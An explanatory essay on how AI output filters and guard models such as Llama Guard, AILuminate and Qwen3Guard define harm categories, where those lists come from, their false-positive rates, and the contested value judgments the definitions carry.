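# Contested value judgments in the category schemes of AI output filters

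## What an output filter is and where its categories come from

An output filter is a component that checks what an AI system or online platform is about to show, then blocks it, flags it or lets it pass. Companies use these filters on chatbots, image generators and social networks to catch threats, sexual material involving children, instructions for making weapons and much else. A filter's makers list and define the harms it should look for and, usually, the groups its rules protect. These items, their definitions and the relations between them make up the filter's ontology, which engineers more often call a "taxonomy". A single item, such as "hate" or "sexual content", is a category.

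Much of a typical ontology is uncontroversial. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with nerve gas. Other entries depend on questions people disagree about, such as whether selling sex is a crime, or whether an insult to someone's party is as bad as an insult to someone's religion. Whoever writes the list has to answer these questions, and the filter then applies those answers to every text it handles. The people who wrote the texts rarely learn that there was a choice to make.

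### From text to verdict

Suppose a museum uses an AI assistant to draft exhibition labels, and the assistant writes this caption for a photograph of a disability rights march: "Onlookers called the marchers cripples. The marchers wanted ramps, and buses they could board, and they kept walking." The caption is about as harmless as text containing the word "cripples" can be.

The caption goes through the filter before it reaches the screen. Mozilla.ai publishes a software library for running other organisations' filters. *Taxonomy*, its page of definitions, distinguishes filters that screen the user's prompt from those that screen the model's response, though one filter can do both. Some filters return only a yes or no, some name a category, and some produce a score.

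OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free filtering service for developers, lists 13 categories. For each category, the service returns a score between 0 and 1, which expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs there, and a true-or-false flag. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The filter flags a category when its score is above a threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless text, such as museum captions.

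OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so the museum could withhold a flagged caption, send it to a curator or show it anyway. OpenAI also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, which suggests that a caption reporting an insult in order to record it could be flagged too. Because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind the service, the same caption could pass this year and fail next year even if nobody changes the rules, and developers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them.

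### Three kinds of filter

The oldest and simplest filter is a word list. Any term on the list triggers the filter. If "cripples" is on the list, a caption containing it fails, no matter who is speaking or why. Anyone who can see the list can predict which text will fail.

To build a trained classifier, annotators (people who label examples for training or testing) mark thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training adjusts the model until its labels resemble theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it learns what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Whether it marks the museum caption as unsafe therefore depends on whether the examples included histories that quote insults, and on how the annotators marked them.

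Guard models, a newer version of the same idea, are language models trained to sort prompts or answers into the categories of an ontology. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model, which received the list of categories with the conversation and answered "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. "Unsafe" from a guard model means that the text violates a category on the list it was given. To train the model to judge only by that list, the Meta team deleted the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe".

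Written-policy classifiers go further and take the whole written policy as input each time they classify something, so editing the policy changes the rules. OpenAI released two of these models in October 2025, both called gpt-oss-safeguard. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the model receives the policy as its standing instruction and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The museum could add a rule that historical accounts may quote insults without retraining the model.

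All of these count as rule-based here, because in each case someone decided what is forbidden before the caption arrived, and the verdict should follow from that decision. The label fits a word list perfectly but the rest less well, because a trained model only approximates its rules, even when it works from a written policy. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model agreed with the reference labels in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. The test was hard because OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every verdict matched, so accuracy on a single policy must be at least as high. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that works from the policy text. A critic of a trained filter therefore needs to examine how the model applies the rule as well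 as the rule itself.

### The parts of an ontology

The caption can also be checked against each category in a scheme. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, which describes a later and widely used guard model, lists 14 harm categories, from violent crimes to misinformation about voting. Only one of them, hate, comes close to covering the caption.

Meta's definition of hate covers any response that would "demean or dehumanize people" on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. The onlookers demeaned the marchers, but the definition doesn't specify whether a sentence reporting this also demeans them, so that judgment is left to the model. Definitions differ a good deal in how they treat reporting and endorsing. OpenAI's violence category covers anything that depicts violence, which is why the war film is flagged, while Meta's category for violent crimes covers only responses that enable, encourage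 or endorse them.

The hate category also depends on a list of protected characteristics, the traits that make an attack on people who have them count as hate. Meta's list includes disability. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) leaves out professions, so jeering at striking teachers for being teachers would fall outside its hate category. OpenAI would classify that as harassment, and gives chess players as its example of an unprotected group.

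An exception can allow content that a category's definition would otherwise prohibit. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current standard of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes tests for AI systems. Its guidance to annotators allows otherwise hateful content for educational and documentary purposes if it portrays the victims with respect, so the caption passes. Meta's one-sentence definition of hate contains no such exception, so whether a filter built on it allows the caption depends on the filter's training examples.

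Severity levels are the last part. OpenAI separates hate from threatening hate, and a developer can treat them differently. Other schemes add a label between safe and unsafe. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, lets annotators mark doubtful cases as "Needs Caution", and the filter's operator later decides whether to block or allow them. An annotator unsure about the caption could use that label, and the museum would then have to decide whether to block the caption.

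### Where the lists come from

A filter's categories can come from company policy or from law. When Meta built the first Llama Guard in 2023, Inan and colleagues observed that there was no single standard and wrote their own list of six categories, based on the risks that developers commonly tried to reduce. Vidgen and colleagues drew on law. They gave priority to activities that are illegal almost everywhere, citing a set of model criminal codes for countries emerging from conflict, and for hate they used American and British discrimination law. Even when categories come from law, someone must still choose the jurisdiction.

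The third source is other people's lists and data. For AEGIS2.0, the NVIDIA team started with the categories that overlapped with four existing schemes, those of OpenAI, Llama Guard, MLCommons and Perspective (a Google tool for scoring toxic comments), to keep evaluation simple and consistent. That is a fair reason, but this borrowing makes agreement among filters weak evidence of agreement among people. Vidgen and colleagues also reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies to write their list, then compared it with 17 others and found similar categories.

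Filter developers reuse training examples as well as category headings. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on 13,997 prompts and responses. The prompts came from the AI company Anthropic, and Meta's own staff labeled the data. Llama Guard 3 reused that English data, and AEGIS2.0 also includes some prompts from an Anthropic collection.

*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for AI developers, found that the makers of almost all the taxonomies it covered first defined categories from practitioners' experience, earlier research and exploratory attacks on models, then looked for matching prompts. The review suggested an alternative, in which testers invent categories as they go and someone organizes them later. AEGIS2.0 used this approach to a small extent. Annotators who found no fitting category could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their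 own words, and the team condensed their answers into nine further categories. These include "Immoral/Unethical" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", so building categories from the bottom up still involves value judgments, though different people make them.

### From MLCommons to Taiwan

The MLCommons list shows how far one group's choices can spread. A few contributors wrote most of version 0.5 over ten weeks in early 2024, drawing on comments from weekly working-group meetings and interviews with 12 civil society experts from outside the group. They produced 13 hazard categories for testing chatbots in one use, an adult talking to a general-purpose assistant in English. The team based the list on international norms instead of going country by country, and said its fit for other languages and cultures still had to be tested. They also warned against using this preliminary benchmark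 to judge whether a real system was safe.

Meta then adopted all 13 categories of the MLCommons taxonomy for Llama Guard 3 and added one for abuse of tools that run computer code. Every guard model followed its own policy and did best on tests that shared that policy, and Meta hoped a common list would let people compare the models. The list had been made for testing chatbots, and Llama Guard 3 used it to filter them in eight languages. The categories of its successor, Llama Guard 4, still follow the MLCommons taxonomy, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

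Mozilla.ai's library inserts all 14 categories each time a developer uses it to run Llama Guard 3 on a text, so the developer gets them without choosing any. The library's documentation page, *Llama Guard*, credits all 14 to MLCommons, although Meta added one of them.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), who work at the laboratories of Chunghwa Telecom, brought the list to Taiwan in *TWGuard*. They objected to safety boundaries "imposed by dominant languages". They took Taiwanese texts from a chat assistant and a popular bulletin board, had at least two people label each candidate for the unsafe class, and trained Llama Guard 3 further on the result. But the policy text they gave the model followed the 2024 MLCommons definitions, so their annotators could decide what counted as unsafe only within categories that came from abroad. Much of the judgment about what is safe also came from abroad. The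 16,832 safe examples were drawn from texts that Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service had scored low on toxicity in a first pass, so a Taiwanese insult that both tools missed could have entered the training data as harmless.

By then MLCommons had changed its own list. The revised standard has 12 categories and treats voting information as a kind of specialised advice. Its examples of sex-related crimes no longer include prostitution, which version 0.5 and Llama Guard 3 both list. Some countries punish prostitution and others license it. The examples are not exhaustive, so the omission does not mean that the standard permits it. TWGuard is still based on the older wording, and revising the standard does not change filters that others have already trained.

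Written policies also spread by copying. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Developers can edit these policies or paste them in unchanged.

### False positives and false negatives

A filter produces a false positive when it flags content that the chosen standard allows, and a false negative when it passes content that the standard forbids. If the museum adopts the MLCommons standard with its documentary exception, a flag on the caption is a false positive. The same flag is correct if the museum has a house rule against printing that word on a wall.

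Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 prompts, of which their annotators had marked 133 as unsafe and 532 as safe. It wrongly flagged 14 of the safe prompts, a false positive rate of 2.6%, and missed 58 of the unsafe ones, or 43.6%. About 69% of the misses were mock questions in the style of Taiwanese gossip boards, which look innocent if read literally. After the extra training, the false positive rate fell to 0.2% and the share of unsafe prompts missed fell to 6%. Some of this gain is agreement with a particular group of annotators, because the same labelling process produced both the training and the test data. But some of it is broader, since TWGuard also did better than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a separate collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

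Whether a filter's flag counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Qwen3Guard, a rival guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. In a strict setting that counts controversial content as unsafe, it flagged 21 prompts that the annotators had marked safe, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it might mean for the Taiwan Strait. The annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion, so the flag counted as an error. Chu and colleagues add that the topic is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking regions, where an operator might want it flagged. They expect similar differences between Taiwan and Singapore over prompts about same-sex marriage.

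Published error rates also depend on what the testers consider harmless, though this usually goes unmentioned. Meta reported a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on its own English test. Mozilla.ai ran Llama Guard 3 on two public sets of prompts and measured 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench. Some of that gap may come from harder prompts and the rest from a different idea of what is harmless, but the percentages alone don't show how much each contributes.

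## How a definition can carry a value judgment

Meta's rule against hate depends on the verb "demean". Someone who calls a sentence demeaning is both describing it as lowering someone and objecting to it. The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concept" for ideas like this, which both describe and evaluate. Other examples are courage, kindness and cruelty. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "right", evaluate while describing almost nothing.

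Anyone can check whether a caption contains the word "cripples", but to decide whether it demeans anyone, an annotator needs some view of how people should speak to or about each other, or at least the ability to predict how the policy writer would judge the caption.

Philosophers disagree about how significant this is. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* calls the precise definition of thickness elusive. One doubt is whether the disapproval is part of the word's meaning. Perhaps "demeaning" only describes a kind of treatment, and listeners infer the disapproval because nearly everyone who uses the word disapproves of that treatment. This matters less for a filter, because a company that bans demeaning speech expresses disapproval by banning it. Either way, someone has to decide which speech the word covers.

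### Contested concepts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fierce newspaper column, and the draft includes the line "Nobody who still goes to Mass can think for himself." A Catholic reader may object that the line treats every practising Catholic as a fool. A defender may answer that it attacks submission to a church's authority, and that people have always criticised churches for what they do to believers. Both understand the sentence, but they disagree about what counts as demeaning.

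Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why disputes about art, democracy and social justice never end, even though the participants offer decent arguments. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no points or referees. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve or spin. The team that plays best is the champion, and each team's supporters sincerely say that theirs does, because each group weighs the parts of the same game differently.

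Gallie set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit something with value. What it values must have several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity, and must be open to change that nobody can predict. Each side must know that others contest its use of the word and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie added the last two conditions to rule out cases where people merely use one word for two different things. All sides must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition maintains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

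"Demeaning speech" fits these conditions after one adjustment. Gallie's concepts credit achievements, and demeaning someone is a failure, so the contested concept has to be the opposite achievement, speaking to and about people as equals. Its parts include what the speaker meant, how the target takes it, how the words rank one group against another, and whether the remark concerns people or their beliefs. The Catholic reader and the columnist's defender rank these parts differently, but both would accept some clear cases of demeaning speech, such as propaganda that called Jews vermin. The last condition is the least certain, because it's hard to say whether arguing about the word makes anyone speak better. Gallie had the same worry about "democracy", where he thought the competition might simply intensify the conflict.

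### From concept to score

Measurement theorists in the social sciences describe four steps in turning an idea into a number. A researcher starts with a broad concept, with all the meanings people attach to it, and chooses one definition. The researcher then builds an instrument to detect whatever fits that definition and uses it to score each case.

The broad concept of demeaning speech covers everything the two readers argued about. A policy writer might define the term by intention (the speaker means to express contempt), by reception (a reasonable member of the group would take the words as an insult) or by ranking (the words place a group below others, whatever anyone meant or felt). Suppose a lapsed Catholic says the line about Mass to her churchgoing sisters at Christmas, and they all laugh. She means no contempt and they take no offence, so the line isn't demeaning under the definition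 by intention, and probably isn't under the one by reception. It is still demeaning under the definition by ranking, because it describes churchgoers as people who can't think.

The filter is the instrument, and the score is the number or verdict it gives each text. By this stage, the policy writer has settled most of the dispute by choosing the definition. Validation checks the scores only against that definition.

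*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates arguments about how to measure an agreed idea from arguments about which idea to measure. It calls the second kind "debates about values". One of its examples is COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, answered that Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

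Better engineering couldn't satisfy both sides, as some arithmetic shows. Take two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose that in each group the tool catches 80% of the reoffenders, and that 80% of the people it rates high risk do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. A high-risk rating is equally accurate in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that the mathematics hid this from the people most affected. They ask whoever does the measuring to state which idea they chose, but don't require everyone to agree on one first.

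Often nobody makes the choice deliberately. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers focus on building instruments and neglect to define what unfairness means in the given setting, which makes the results subjective and ambiguous. The same can happen with "demeaning". If the guidance doesn't define the word, one annotator will judge by intention and another by ranking, and the model will learn a mix of the two that nobody chose.

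Alexandrova has a useful name for the statements that come out of this process. A "mixed claim" is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, and so is "demeaning posts fell after the new filter arrived". The evidence for such a claim can be excellent, but the definition limits what anyone can find. Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper by Kahneman and Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth promotes well-being therefore depends partly on which of these a researcher calls well-being. (Inductive risk, the question of how much evidence to demand when mistakes are costly, is a separate matter.)

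She also argues that choosing a definition leads to further value judgments. A psychologist who defines well-being as authentic happiness must then say what makes happiness authentic. Similarly, a policy writer who asks what "a reasonable member of the group" would feel must decide who belongs to the group and which of its members are reasonable.

### Defining people for a purpose

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways of asking what something is. In a conceptual inquiry, the question is what people mean by a word. In a descriptive inquiry, it is what real kind of thing, if any, their use of the word picks out. In an analytical inquiry, it is what people need the concept for and which definition would best serve that purpose. Filter definitions mostly belong to the analytical kind, because a policy writer wants a definition that serves a particular task.

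Haslanger wanted her definition of gender to help fight injustice. She defined gender by social position, with women as the subordinate class, and she accepted that on this account a person could be a woman without having a female body. She didn't present it as the only acceptable definition. A doctor planning cervical screening, for example, needs one based on anatomy.

Many people reject the whole approach because they hold that "woman" already means an adult human female, and that a theorist who redefines it has changed the subject. Haslanger replied that everyday concepts are vague enough to leave some room for redefinition, and proposed two conditions for borrowing an everyday word. The new meaning should keep the word's central functions, and the borrowing should be politically defensible in its goals, effects and underlying values. Other philosophers share her interest in social categories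 but dispute her results. Haslanger (2013) lists some of their challenges, including that race is both biological and social, that it is neither, and that race and gender aren't hierarchical.

Anyone defining a group must also choose whether to treat it as a set of people who share a trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to causal diagrams that treat groups this way. Their main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard causal analysis holds the department fixed to isolate the effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the belief that mathematics suits men is part of what sex means as a social status, so an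 analyst can't remove that belief and assume the category stays the same.

They compare this with religion. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a temple, the result wouldn't be Catholicism with one detail changed. They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but because earlobes have no social meaning, the rejections aren't the special wrong that people call discrimination.

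Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument bears on a simple test of filters, in which a tester changes the group named in a sentence and expects the same score. A tester might replace "Mass" with "chapel" in the columnist's line to see whether Methodists get the same protection as Catholics. But the original draws on an old charge that Catholics let the Pope think for them, and the new version doesn't, so the two sentences may not be equally insulting. A supporter of the test can answer that every group deserves the same protection whatever its history, and that an outsider can at least check whether the scores match. Someone who regards sex as a bodily trait with social consequences will also reject the argument's starting point, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't defend in full. An engineer who writes such a test takes a side in this dispute, probably without knowing about it.

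### Where the judgment can hide

The simplest way to hide a value judgment is to keep the rule private. A company may publish the heading "hate" but not its guidance to annotators, so a writer whose text is removed can only guess why. Sometimes no written rule exists, and the judgment is found only in thousands of labels. Alexandrova points out that a scientist can take on a value judgment just by following the standard procedure of her field. Similarly, an engineer who trains a filter on data someone else labelled takes on the judgments in those labels.

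A company can also publish a rule without giving reasons. If a policy protects religion but not political party and doesn't explain the difference, readers can see where the line is but not whether anyone considered putting it elsewhere. Alexandrova calls the failure to notice one's own value judgments "inattention", and quotes a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" In *Is Well-being a Number?* she complains that the makers of psychological tests turn the philosophical question of what well-being is into a technical one. A filter team does the same if it defends a definition only by reporting how often its annotators agreed.

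The judgment can also lie in a missing option. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a website that won't create an account until the user selects "Male" or "Female". They connect it with the work of Bowker and Star, who argued that apparently technical decisions about naming things and storing data are political. People disagree about whether such a form needs another option, since some consider the two an accurate record of sex and others believe neither lets them answer truthfully. The form's data can't help settle this, because every record contains one of the two answers even if the user wanted a third. Similarly, if a filter's list of groups leaves one out, attacks on that group never appear in its hate statistics.

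Labels for opinions can have gaps too. In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) revisit an earlier study in which they used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long outdated, to label posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo as pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. They then worked with subject experts to move many of the "neutral" posts to "pro-Russian", including one reporting that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy.

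Rogers and Zhang suspected that safety training had pushed the model towards neutral labels, but the choice of labels may also have contributed. Their instructions described neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame. A report about Hungary could fit that description and still help Russia's case, but none of the three labels covered both. When Rogers and Zhang gave the posts to four other models, the models agreed closely with one another and disagreed with the experts. This doesn't show who was right, since the models and the experts may have understood "neutral" differently.

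### Objections

One objection is that a definition is only a stipulation. Alexandrova finds a version of this objection in the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished appraising something from estimating how far it meets a given standard. A scientist can estimate without endorsing the standard. Likewise, a filter's makers could say, "If 'demeaning' means what section 4 of our policy says, then this post is demeaning." People who dislike section 4 can accept that statement.

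Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose what follows the "if". Scientists could adopt the ordinary meaning, but ordinary people disagree even within one community. They could study every meaning, but the list has no natural end. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but then they would have to consult them again at each step of the research, and would waste what they had learned about values from the facts. Studying the consequences of divorce, for example, led researchers to see it as a chance for personal growth as well as a loss.

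A shorter reply for filters is that a block isn't conditional, since the post also disappears for people who reject section 4. The company also borrows the force of an ordinary word when it tells a user that a post was "hateful", so Haslanger's two conditions for borrowing words apply. The objection does succeed when a company claims less, saying that a post falls under rule 7 and that it adopted rule 7 because advertisers asked for it. People can still dislike the rule, but the company has been open that its definition is a stipulation.

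Many categories cause hardly any dispute, and the argument here doesn't apply to their central cases. "Catholics are vermin", for example, is demeaning whether one judges by intention, reception or ranking. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a finding holds under all the main rival definitions, because if it does, nobody needs to choose between them. A filter team could measure how much the choice matters by labelling 1,000 real texts under each definition. If 990 get the same verdict every time, the choice affects only the other ten. The team should then check who wrote those ten, since they may all come from one group of users. Choosing which rival definitions to include is also a value judgment, though a team can reduce the problem by including any that a substantial number of its users would defend.

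Defenders of filters can also say that a published rule isn't hidden. This is true of the rule itself, and a company that also publishes its reasons and the alternatives it rejected has hidden very little. But a bare list of categories doesn't acknowledge that other value assumptions exist and that the disagreement is partly about values, as Alexandrova wants researchers to do. Readers are also unlikely to notice that the list leaves out a group unless they belong to it.

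### Telling contested from vague

A vague category has unclear edges. Gallie thought that contested concepts are vague as well, so finding a blurred edge doesn't settle which kind a team is dealing with. His conditions suggest a test that a team could run with people on both sides of a disputed case:

1. Give both sides the same facts about the text, its author and its audience. If they now agree, the dispute was about the facts.
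2. Offer them a sharp line, then a different one. If both sides would accept either line as long as everyone applies it consistently, the category was merely vague.
3. Offer them two words in place of one. If that satisfies everyone, they were using one word for two ideas.
4. Ask each side to explain the other's reasons and to name a clear case that both accept. If they can do this and still disagree, the category is contested.

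Graphic violence is mostly a vague category, because two reviewers who differ over whether a bloodstained shirt counts will probably both accept any clear rule that treats all films alike. In the argument over the sentence about Mass, however, the Catholic reader won't accept a definition by intention just because it is clear, since it would excuse every sincere anticlerical insult. The columnist's defender will resist a definition by ranking, because it could forbid much serious criticism of religion. Splitting the word into "insulting to believers" and "critical of belief" doesn't help, as they would still argue over which label fits the sentence and which one should get a text blocked.

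The fourth question is needed because people can contest almost anything. The encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* reports that a scholar named Clarke distinguished between calling a concept "contested", which describes the contest, and calling it "contestable", which attributes part of the contest to the concept itself. Tobacco companies disputed for decades that smoking was harmful, but that dispute had more to do with the companies than with the concept of harm. The result also depends on who takes part, since five colleagues who work in the same office and read the same newspaper may find that all their categories are merely vague.

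### What the disputants disagree about

Philosophers would explain the dispute between the Catholic reader and the columnist's defender in different ways. A moral realist holds that there is a fact about whether the line demeans Catholics, so at least one of the two is mistaken, even if nobody can prove which. A relativist holds that the answer depends on the standards of a community or a person, so both may be right by their own standards. An expressivist holds that calling the line demeaning mainly expresses disapproval of it, so the two could agree on all the facts and still have conflicting attitudes.

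Gallie disagreed with people he called "attitude-moralists", who held that only the testable facts in a moral dispute are significant. He imagined a wavering supporter of one skittles team who watches a brilliant performance by another and changes sides. Loyal fans of the other teams don't convert, but they admit that the performance counted for something. He concluded that reasons can have force in a dispute that no argument will end, and that a change of mind can be rational for the person who makes it. He also conceded that differences of attitude with no logical justification lie behind such disputes, and an expressivist could accept much of his account.

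Disagreement about a value judgment doesn't show that the relativist is right. Nineteenth-century doctors argued for decades about whether cholera spread through bad air or dirty water, and it was spreading through water the whole time. Moral disputes may be different, because no experiment settles them, and Gallie stressed that contested concepts never suffer the decisive defeat that ends most scientific theories. But a question can have an answer even when people have no agreed way to find it. A relativist needs a further argument, for instance that nothing beyond a community's standards could make a value judgment true.

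Policy writers don't have to decide whether moral claims state facts before they write a rule. Alexandrova designed her proposals for mixed claims to suit people on both sides of that question. Filter testers don't have to decide it either when they count false positives against a chosen standard. A moral realist can accept their count and still say that the standard is wrong, so counting this way doesn't commit testers to relativism.

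## Which harms are listed, and what counts as political

A filter's designers have to choose which harms to list before anyone can argue about how those harms are defined. They might include demeaning speech, for instance, but leave out wrong polling hours. Three current lists show how much these choices differ. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the 13 categories of the company's free filtering service. AILuminate, the MLCommons standard for testing chatbots, has 12 hazards. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sets out nine categories for Alibaba's guard model.

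### Three lists of harms

Six of OpenAI's 13 categories are harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven are narrower versions of these, such as hate that includes a threat. OpenAI has no category for privacy, copyright, misinformation or politics. AILuminate covers privacy, intellectual property and defamation, and its category for "specialized advice" includes elections. Qwen3Guard also covers privacy and copyright, and is the only one of the three with a category for politics, "Politically Sensitive Topics". It puts hate under "Unethical Acts" instead of giving it its own category.

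Going by the written definitions, the three lists would sort the same six texts like this:

| Text | OpenAI | AILuminate | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult to Hindus as a group | Hate | Hate | Unethical Acts |
| An insult to a colleague about her singing | Harassment | No category | Unethical Acts |
| A false story that a living mayor takes bribes | No category | Defamation | Unethical Acts or Politically Sensitive Topics |
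| Correct polling hours, with no disclaimer | No category | Specialized Advice | No category |
| A neighbour's private address | No category | Privacy | Personally Identifiable Information |
| The full lyrics of a new song | No category | Intellectual Property | Copyright Violation |

These differences determine what an operator can count without building its own check. A newspaper that relies on OpenAI's categories can find out how many threats its chatbot made last month, but not how many false stories it told about the mayor. Leaving such stories off the list is defensible because political truth is often unsettled, and a company that rules on it gains a power that many people, whatever their politics, don't want it to have. The case for including them is that a lie about a candidate can change votes, and a correction after polling day comes too late.

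AILuminate mostly avoids judging political truth. Annotators check voting advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, according to Ghosh and colleagues. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling hours therefore passes if it recommends checking them, while one that gives the right hours without a disclaimer fails. The defamation rule does consider truth, forbidding claims that are both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. False claims about people who died at least 25 years ago are acceptable. Neither rule covers people who died more recently, such as Margaret Thatcher, who died in 2013.

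The standard also classes specialised advice, which includes advice on elections, as a "contextual" hazard, so anyone who considers it irrelevant to their product can leave it out of the test. The standard was meant to be a minimum that would suit every region, and it treats all countries alike.

Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" is the broadest category on any of the three lists. It covers bias, stereotypes, injustice, hate speech, insults, threats, defamation, extremism and misinformation about ethics, plus any behaviour that is legal but "still considered unethical", without specifying by whom. "Unethical" is close to a thin concept, one that evaluates but barely describes, so the category's descriptive content comes almost entirely from its examples. An operator whose log shows 500 unethical acts can't tell whether they were crude jokes or death threats, and can't use the category to block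 the threats and allow the jokes. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a text is an insult or hate speech before blocking it.

In practice, the category's meaning depends partly on Alibaba's other models. To label texts that no person had labelled, the Qwen team had several of its own language models assign a category and kept the most frequent one. The team compared the models' safety labels with a small set of human labels and found close agreement, but this is weaker evidence about whether people would agree on what is unethical.

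### Qwen3Guard and politics in Taiwan

"Politically Sensitive Topics" is an odd name for a category that covers only disinformation. It applies when someone deliberately creates or spreads false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The information must also be demonstrably untrue and create a risk of public deception or social harm. An accurate account of a massacre is therefore safe, however sensitive the topic, and so is an ordinary question about a president.

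The TWGuard results suggest that the model flags much more than the definition covers. It wrongly flagged 18 political prompts, many of which Chu and colleagues describe as general discussion of public figures or related topics. The request for a neutral statement in the voice of Taiwan's president contains no false claim.

The study compared six guard models. Qwen3Guard's false positive rate was 0.039 (21 safe prompts), against 0.002 (one prompt) for TWGuard. Qwen3Guard's rate is for its strict setting, which treats disputed content as unsafe. Its rate in the looser setting was about a third as high. The Taiwanese annotators used nearly the opposite rule, so some disagreement over politics was inevitable. They marked a prompt as unsafe only if a filter should block it outright, and left merely sensitive prompts for the chatbot to answer, because a chatbot can give several points of view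 while a filter can only block or pass.

The comparison also favours TWGuard, because its makers set the local standard themselves and, as they acknowledge, had no second Taiwanese dataset to test the model on. The mix of training examples made a large difference too. When they trained a version on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, its false positive rate rose from 0.002 to 0.009, and without the machine-written examples it rose to 0.017. The gap between 0.039 and 0.002 is thus a poor measure of how much better a local filter is. But a request for a neutral statement on a war isn't disinformation, regardless of how well TWGuard performs.

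Several missing details make the 18 political errors hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues don't report how many of the 532 safe prompts were political, so the share that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged is unknown. They also don't report which category it assigned to the 18 prompts. It may have treated the request to speak as the president as an attempt to manipulate the chatbot. They sorted errors by subject for only two rival models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wasn't one of them. It had the highest false positive rate, 0.070, even though it used the Llama Guard policy, and its errors may have been political too.

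If the political category is responsible, the training method may explain why. The Qwen team produced examples for each category by giving language models related keywords, such as "TNT" and "C4" for explosives. A model trained on political examples made this way could learn to react to the names of presidents and disputed territories. This explanation is only a guess, because the team tried to prevent such mistakes by pairing unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake.

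Mandarin training data can't be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA's NemoGuard was also trained on a large Mandarin collection that didn't distinguish between regions, and its false positive rate stayed below 1%. The TWGuard study shows only that one filter's strict setting conflicts with one Taiwanese team's idea of ordinary political talk. To measure how much political standards differ between regions, researchers would need people in Taipei, Singapore and Beijing to label the same prompts.

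### China's list of risks

Governments also help decide which harms go on the list. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the official work of registering and testing them. According to the standard, providers need a common baseline because generative AI has brought many new security risks as well as convenience.

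The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values" and puts pornography and the promotion of violence alongside inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism and harming the national image. The second covers discrimination. The other three cover business offences such as leaking trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medical information.

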